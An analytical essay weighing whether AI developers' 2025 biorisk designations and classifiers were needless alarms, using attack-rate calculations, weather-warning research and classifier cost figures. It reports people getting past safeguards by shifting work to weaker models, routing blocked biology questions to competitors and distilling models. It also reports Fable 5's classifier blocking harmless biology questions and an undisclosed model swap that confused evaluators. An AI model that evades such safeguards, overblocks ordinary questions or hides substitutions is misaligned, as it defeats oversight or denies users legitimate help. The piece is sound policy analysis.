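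In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because classifiers on the stronger models block such work, the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the two models Anthropic had left under ASL-2. Anthropic judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. A third user had the newer Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let this through because the project aimed to weaken a virus. They also let through most of the work in the last two cases, on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons.

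Anthropic banned these users but did not accuse any of them of intending harm or take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. All of the users were working scientists rather than the novices the 2025 thresholds were about. But Anthropic deliberately picked cases in which intent was hard to judge, so it may have left out cruder cases.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, but the company had a decent reason, since naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could put them in danger.

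Anthropic wrote that tests of Opus 4 "clearly showed" that it was well below the threshold for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The ASL-3 safeguards were there to stop novices, so this is not an admission that they were needless in 2025, although readers could mistake it for one.

### How much 18 quiet months prove

The evidential value of a quiet period depends on how many attacks people should have expected. Suppose attacks happen independently of one another at a steady average rate of *r* a year. The probability of seeing none in *t* years is then exp(−*rt*). Let *a* be the yearly rate if models make no difference, and *b* the higher rate if they do. After *t* years without an attack, the odds in favour of the higher rate should be multiplied by

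exp(−*bt*) / exp(−*at*) = exp(−(*b* − *a*)*t*).

A factor near 1 means the quiet period is almost no evidence either way, and a factor near 0 means it is strong evidence against the higher rate. The table assumes one attack every 50 years without AI (*a* = 0.02) and a quiet period of 1.5 years. The last column is for someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely.

| Attacks per year if models help (*b*) | Factor after 1.5 quiet years | A 50% belief in the higher rate becomes |
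|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 48.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 43.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 32.7% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4.9% |

After 18 months without an attack, anyone who expected two a year should have mostly abandoned that view. But those 18 months are almost no evidence against the view that models would triple the rate, from one attack every 50 years to one every 17. It would take about 75 years without an attack to get equally strong evidence against a tripling. Yet a tripling would matter a great deal if one of those attacks could kill millions of people.

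These rates are made up, because nobody knows the real ones. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The answer also depends on what counts as an attack. If *a* covers every small poisoning and is ten times higher, at 0.2, a tripling gives a factor of 0.55, which is worth noticing but far from a refutation.

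The calculation also favors the critics because it counts months in which an attacker might still have been preparing. Anthropic's definition of the threshold allowed an attacker up to a year of work. Someone who began on the day Opus 4 came out might not have finished until May 2026, which leaves only about half a year in which a completed attack could have shown up. Over half a year, even the prediction of two attacks a year gets a factor of 0.37. Failed attempts and arrests could show up sooner, so the Indian plot and the banned accounts deserve as much attention as the lack of an epidemic.

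The absence of attacks therefore counts against a developer only if that developer predicted frequent attacks soon. The designations contained no such prediction. Amodei came closer in an essay that Transformer quoted. He thought there might be many people who would kill millions if it were easy, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". Critics can object that "sooner or later" is too vague to test, but 18 months without such an attack don't prove it wrong.

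Few people who could make biological weapons try to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and some of those graduates could presumably do a lot of damage. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The rarity of attacks doesn't show that a doctorate in microbiology is useless for making weapons. Batalis's explanation is that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon".

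In the same way, a model could help novices a good deal and the yearly rate of attacks might still barely move.

### Working safeguards and needless ones

Even the stronger result, against two attacks a year, assumes that people could use the models freely, but Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had safeguards from the day they came out. There should have been no attacks through those models whether the safeguards worked or were needless.

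The same formula shows roughly how much this matters. If *e* is the share of the extra attacks that safeguards prevent, the expected rate of attacks falls from *b* to *a* + (1 − *e*)(*b* − *a*). If unguarded models would cause two attacks a year and safeguards stop 90 per cent of the increase, the expected rate is about 0.22 a year, and the factor after 18 quiet months rises from 0.05 to 0.74. The safeguards therefore reduce the quiet period from strong evidence against a dangerous model to weak evidence.

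A company that cited 18 months without an attack as proof that its classifiers had saved lives would be making the same mistake as critics who cite it as proof that the classifiers were unnecessary, because both would be assuming they knew what would have happened without the classifiers.

The evidence is mixed on whether the safeguards were really stopping people. The Journal's reporting suggests that OpenAI's safeguards let some people through. If novices did get usable guides and nothing happened, critics can fairly say that the classifiers don't fully explain the absence of attacks. The Cambridge researchers also found that terrorist groups easily got around chatbots' guardrails, although the uses the researchers described were conventional, and the biology classifiers don't cover those.

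But a leaked guide is different from sustained help. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, expects an attacker to need help over weeks or months. That would give the company time to notice and close the account. On this view, safeguards that fail on a given day can still stop the project. OpenAI did suspend the accounts that the Journal wrote about.

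Anthropic's cases are better evidence that safeguards change what people do. The bird flu researcher ended up on the weakest models, and the reseller's programmers wrote a test to check that forbidden biology questions went to a more permissive competitor instead of Claude. People don't go to that trouble over a safeguard that does nothing. But these were professionals who knew what they wanted, and their behaviour doesn't show whether any novice gave up after a refusal. The cases also can't show whether anyone never tried because they expected to be caught, since such people leave no record.

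### The argument from open-weight models

The critics' best answer is to look at models without such safeguards. Sacks argued this way about the blackmail experiment. For biology, the argument is that anyone can now download a model about as good as Opus 4 and remove any protections it has. If Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, these models should have caused the harm that ASL-3 kept Opus 4 from causing.

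How much this proves depends on when such models arrived. Adler (2025), who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, wrote in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, a week after Opus 4's release, that others would match it soon. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a precedent. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its o1 reasoning model, DeepSeek released a freely downloadable model that roughly matched it.

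With the same delay, an open-weight model would match Opus 4 in about September 2025, or in May 2026 if the delay were a year, which would be slow by that standard. Both dates are estimates for general ability, and a model can catch up in programming while it lags in virology. Adler reports that Anthropic tested DeepSeek's early 2025 model and found that it had few if any guardrails against bioweapons questions but was not yet very good at answering them.

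A model trained on another model's answers does not inherit that model's safeguards, but there is some reason to think it gains biological skill along with other abilities. Anthropic says that seven Chinese developers have trained their own models on Claude's answers without permission. In Anthropic's experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology.

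So people have had unguarded models of roughly this standard for between 7 and 15 months. If such models caused two attacks a year, the factor would be about 0.31 after 7 months and 0.08 after 15. If they tripled the rate of a rare event, it would be 0.98 after 7 months and 0.95 after 15. If an attacker needs a year to prepare, a completed attack could have appeared only in about the last three months, even counting from the earlier date.

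The argument helps the critics in one respect, because it avoids the objection that the safeguards explain the absence of attacks. It is a good reply to anyone who says that only classifiers prevent a wave of biological attacks. But it relies on a shorter period without attacks, and it cannot exclude a small increase in the likelihood of a rare event, which is the kind of danger the developers said they could not rule out.

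The absence of cases is also better evidence about blackmail than about biological weapons. A model inclined to blackmail people could do it during any of its millions of tasks, without anyone's help, so a year without cases would be strong evidence that it had no such inclination. A biological weapon requires a person who wants one, a place to work, materials, and the patience to fail many times. Adler conceded that Anthropic might be wrong about the risk, that few people want to do such harm, and that materials might be harder to get than the developers feared. If he was right about the last two points, attacks would be rare even if everyone had a capable model without safeguards.

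Critics could draw the more modest and sounder conclusion that once an attacker can switch to an equally good open-weight model without safeguards, the safeguards on Opus 4 prevent less harm than they did in May 2025. That is a reason to reconsider those safeguards, or at least to expect little from them. Adler drew a different conclusion from the same facts, calling for compulsory testing and international agreements. Neither conclusion shows that the original designation was a false alarm.

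### Why the hacking warning was easier to check

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos could be checked within weeks, because software makers such as Mozilla could test the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws on their own products. By June, Epoch AI had reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much Mythos helped in practice with finding them. Anthropic was therefore largely right about the model's ability to exploit flaws but may have oversold its ability to find them.

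Defenders can discover a model's hacking ability without waiting for an attack, because they can legally use it to find flaws in a browser, just as an attacker would. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* explains that a model can find a weakness, write the code to exploit it and run that code entirely on a computer, whereas a biological weapon requires physical work in a laboratory. SecureBio therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge gradually, with no clear line that a model visibly crosses.

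Hackers also attack so often that changes show up quickly. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 organisations a year, or about 19 a week. If a new model doubled that, investigators would count about 38 a week and notice the change within a month. If biological attacks doubled from one every 50 years to one every 25, it would take about 150 years without an attack to bring the factor down to 0.05.

There is plenty of evidence of harm from AI-assisted hacking, which supports the warnings people made in 2025 that models would help hackers. Anthropic's September account describes suspected Russian spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, many in Ukraine, and automatically rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it. In another case, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

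None of those cases involved Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, and credits their safeguards. On its own, that finding would be as ambiguous as the lack of biological attacks, since one would expect the same result if the models were harmless. But thousands of repaired flaws show what attackers could have done with Mythos. By contrast, when a biology classifier blocks a conversation, the developer may ban the account but usually never learns whether the person could have made the weapon or even wanted to.

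## What unneeded alarms cost

A precaution can be reasonable when a developer takes it and still do considerable harm if it proves unnecessary. One such harm is the loss of trust. According to Premise 5 of the crying-wolf argument, repeated false alarms justify discounting later ones. People who make the argument usually also assume that the public will discount later alarms, whether or not this is justified. Researchers have tested that assumption for decades, mainly by studying weather warnings.

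### False alarms about the weather

In 1984 the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published a series of laboratory experiments on the "false alarm effect", in which a warning loses credibility when the threat does not arrive. The first experiments used a simple threat, and later ones examined how fear, self-protection and task performance affect one another. Breznitz used intense threats because he wanted to find the main effect before studying how people differ. Such experiments can show that the effect exists, but they are a poor guide to its size in ordinary life.

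Two hurricanes in the summer of 1996 provided a more natural test. Residents of the South Carolina coast evacuated for Bertha and then for Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina instead. In *Crying Wolf*, Dow (1998) and a fellow geographer, Susan Cutter, studied whether people responded differently the second time, what had convinced them to leave, and whose information they trusted. They found little sign that the first evacuation had made people less willing to leave again. Dow also considered both evacuations warranted, although neither storm hit the state.

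The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Simmons and Sutter compared places rather than following the same people over time, so some other difference between the places could explain part of the result. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

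American forecasters have since become more sparing with warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they raise fewer false alarms than before but miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. The newspaper attributed this to "a higher threshold for warning" rather than a change in the forecasters' skill. Simmons thought reducing false alarms had merit despite the risks.

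Other researchers doubt that false alarms so easily make the public complacent. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, did not support that fear. One difficulty is that people disagree widely about what counts as a false alarm. Another survey project found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted how residents responded to warnings, but not what they thought the ratio was. People may therefore react to a poor record without being able to describe it, which would help explain why surveys and casualty figures support different conclusions.

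LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, avoided some of these problems with a controlled experiment. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reported that the 354 participants showed a significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size, which LeClerc and Joslyn believed was the first found in a controlled experiment on weather decisions. Slightly lowering the false-alarm rate did not significantly change whether people followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing did, and it also improved their decisions.

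### From tornadoes to AI models

In its factual form, premise 5 is partly true. Some people do discount warnings after many false alarms, though less reliably than in the fable. But participants in the salting experiment found out each time whether the roads would have frozen, and residents of a tornado zone know by evening whether a tornado came. The audience for a biology designation gets no such feedback. Nobody has established which models were really over the threshold, so nobody can work out a false-alarm ratio. The closest equivalent is Active Site's laboratory trial, whose results appeared eight months after it began and did not rule out a modest uplift.

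A tornado warning works only if people believe it and take shelter, whereas a classifier works even on people who have never heard of it. Lost trust would hurt a developer mainly when it tried to persuade regulators to write rules or competitors to adopt the same safeguards. These small, expert groups can ask to see the evidence, and competitors can run the same tests on their own models, so they have less need than the public to judge a warning by whether the last one came true. They also have their own interests, and a competitor that doesn't want to pay for classifiers may cite a year without observed harm as its reason, whatever it privately thinks of the danger.

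The finding about probabilities likely carries over best. Anthropic and OpenAI described their uncertainty in words, without numbers. Even a rough published estimate, such as a one in five chance that the model was over the threshold, would have shown readers that the companies expected to be wrong most of the time. Critics could also have held the companies to that estimate.

The weather research applies very well to classifiers that block harmless questions. When a classifier blocks a student's question about cell biology, the student knows at once that the question was harmless, and may see the same mistake again ten minutes later. A blocked question is therefore much closer to the salting experiment than a designation is.

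### What the classifiers cost

Classifiers are models themselves, so running them takes computing power. In January 2025, four months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 additional refusals.

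Both the added computation and the refusals of harmless queries then fell sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from 2026, describes a system that would add only about 1 per cent to the computation Opus 4 requires. It first checks signals that the main model already produces while writing an answer, which takes almost no extra computation, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Because this first check leads to a second check rather than a refusal, it can be oversensitive. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic reports that this is 87 per cent lower than the earlier rate, but the comparison is rough because the two rates come from different models and samples.

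Under the decision rule, a safeguard that imposes less of a burden is worth having against a less likely danger. If computing were the only burden, the fall from 23.7 to 1 per cent would justify the same classifier even if harm were only about a twenty-fourth as likely.

ASL-3 also includes security controls for the model's weights, and their cost is harder for outsiders to see. When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it said it had been able to implement the whole standard "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It had good reason to notice if that were untrue, since it was then explaining why it might not be able to afford the higher levels on its own. On these figures, if the 2025 designation of Opus 4 was unnecessary, the mistake cost the company fairly little and was barely noticeable to most users.

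### Fable 5 and ordinary biology

The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 restricted users much more than the classifiers on earlier models, which blocked a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was no longer certain that the narrower block was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

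Anthropic reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, a figure that also covers hacking and attempts to copy the model. But the burden fell unevenly, and a biology teacher could hardly have avoided safeguards that a programmer might never have noticed.

Silicon Canals reported that when The Verge and Business Insider tried the model, it passed "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines and the basic mechanisms of cancer. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the classifier interrupted new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, even when the only input was "Hello".

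*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which is unsigned, tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard exam set, 15 in each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
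| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. The overall blocking rate of 36 per cent means little, because the tester chose half the subjects for their closeness to biology, chemistry or medicine. The classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasised, but with 15 questions in each subject, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The school biology result is reliable enough on its own, because even allowing for the small sample, the true blocking rate on questions like these was probably above 80 per cent.

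Outside testers also had trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how, in some of Anthropic's own software, Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions in place of Fable 5, and nothing in the answer showed the switch. Evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model they had been testing. This matters to the wider dispute because critics already complain that outsiders cannot check what developers say about their models.

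Anthropic knew before launching Fable 5 that it would frustrate biologists. It later explained that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. Biologists lost little compared with that delay, since they could still use Opus 4.8, and everyone else got the new model sooner. They did lose a lot compared with what a well-tuned classifier would have allowed. Either way, the refusals are no evidence against the designation of Opus 4, whose classifiers covered much less.

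### Repairs and special access

By August Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. This update cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or help with coursework, and health professionals got more help with clinical questions.

The update did much less for researchers. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The company's examples show why dangerous work is hard to separate from useful research. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work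 on the toxic parts of snake venom.

Opus 5 is a respectable substitute. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Opus 5 answers questions about biology and chemistry directly, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. A researcher therefore loses the difference between the best model and the next best, which may be small for a literature search and large for designing a protein.

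Anthropic has given some idea of how much blocked researchers lose. At the June launch, it said that its protein designers had used Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that 9 of 14 targets had produced strong candidates. A company launching a product has reason to choose flattering examples, but if the figures are even roughly right, Anthropic's own scientists had a considerable advantage over outsiders who were paying for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August, acknowledged that life science research tasks were "currently blocked in our most capable model". It also pointed out that much of the delay in developing drugs comes from policy and operational bottlenecks, so a tenfold gain at an early stage would bring medicines to patients only a little sooner.

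Both companies have tried to reduce this burden by vetting researchers. Anthropic promised a programme for biologists in June and was still calling it a priority in August. By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, life scientists could apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers approved users looser biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

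Vetting is easier for a large drug company than for a graduate student or a small laboratory in a poor country. A scheme that depends on institutional contracts will leave out some people who have good reasons for asking. If the safeguards are stricter than necessary, those people bear most of the remaining burden.

### Whether anyone has stopped listening

If premise 5 describes what has happened to AI developers, then officials and competitors should have begun to dismiss their warnings. The clearest evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which admitted in February 2026 that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry.

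That is a real drawback of designating models on uncertain evidence, but it is not a cry-wolf effect. A cry-wolf effect requires an audience that believed earlier warnings and felt let down, and Anthropic was describing one that had never been persuaded. Anthropic also blamed an anti-regulatory political climate and a shift in attention towards competitiveness and growth. Those would have weakened its case even if it had never designated a model, and there is no good way to separate their effect from that of the "zone of ambiguity".

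Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own. The weakness of the public case did not stop them, but this does not show that they trust Anthropic, since they may have acted on their own test results or to avoid blame.

The American government's response in June 2026 fits the fable even less well. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong enough, officials used export controls to suspend foreign access, and Anthropic took the model down. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported that the concern arose from Amazon research describing ways around the safeguards. Anthropic then worked with Amazon and the authorities, and had restored access by early July. Officials were more worried than the developer, which shows that they took the danger seriously. But because they were responding to another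 company's findings, the episode doesn't show that they trusted Anthropic's own warnings.

The anonymous biologist who complained of "fear-mongering" objects to Anthropic's claims in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* partly because the American government is "actually listening". In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop coming when the boy calls. The biologist expects the opposite problem, that officials will respond with needless restrictions. That is a reasonable fear, but it is a different complaint from premise 5 and needs different evidence. A critic can't easily claim both that the warnings have lost all credibility and that they are about to produce heavy regulation.

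Sacks took the Mythos warning seriously despite his earlier complaints, which is also hard to reconcile with premise 5. One man's reaction proves little about officials in general, but it is what we would expect from an expert audience that can judge a warning on its content.

Developers could still lose that audience by changing how sure they sound. In June, Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 was over the threshold for known weapons. In August, while explaining to annoyed customers why it had blocked their questions, it wrote that its assessments "show that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. The two statements may be compatible, since the June one was about a threshold for people with basic training and the August one was about attackers in general. But a reader who saw only the August statement would think Anthropic had settled the matter. If a later trial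 found little uplift, that reader would be right to trust the company less.

### The cost of acting late

Defenders of early activation reply that all these drawbacks are small compared with the harm of acting too late, since a safeguard cannot undo a release or a theft that has already happened. This reply is stronger for some safeguards than for others.

The case for precaution is strongest for the security of the weights. Once thieves have copied a model, the developer can't get the copy back or add a classifier to it. The same is true of copies downloaded after an open-weight release. Improving security after a theft would protect only later models. A developer that is unsure about a model therefore has good reason to secure the weights before it knows whether the model is dangerous, and most users never notice. The benefit shrinks with time. A stolen copy of Opus 4 would be much less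 useful to an attacker today, because anyone can download models about as good.

The reply is weaker for classifiers. A company that runs a model on its own machines can add a classifier at any time, or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but it can't take back advice the model has already given. Since both companies think a novice would need help over weeks or months, a classifier added a few weeks late might still interrupt most projects, although a skilled attacker who needed only one or two answers would already have them.

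Defenders' better argument is that classifiers take time to build. A developer that waited for proof would have to either run its model unprotected for months or rush out a crude classifier. Fable 5's launch showed that a crude classifier can wrongly block biology students. It also showed that starting early doesn't always prevent this, since Anthropic had already been running ASL-3 classifiers for more than a year. That practice had made its narrow weapons classifier accurate and cheap to run, but when the company decided to cover most of biology, it had to learn much of the job again while customers encountered the mistakes.
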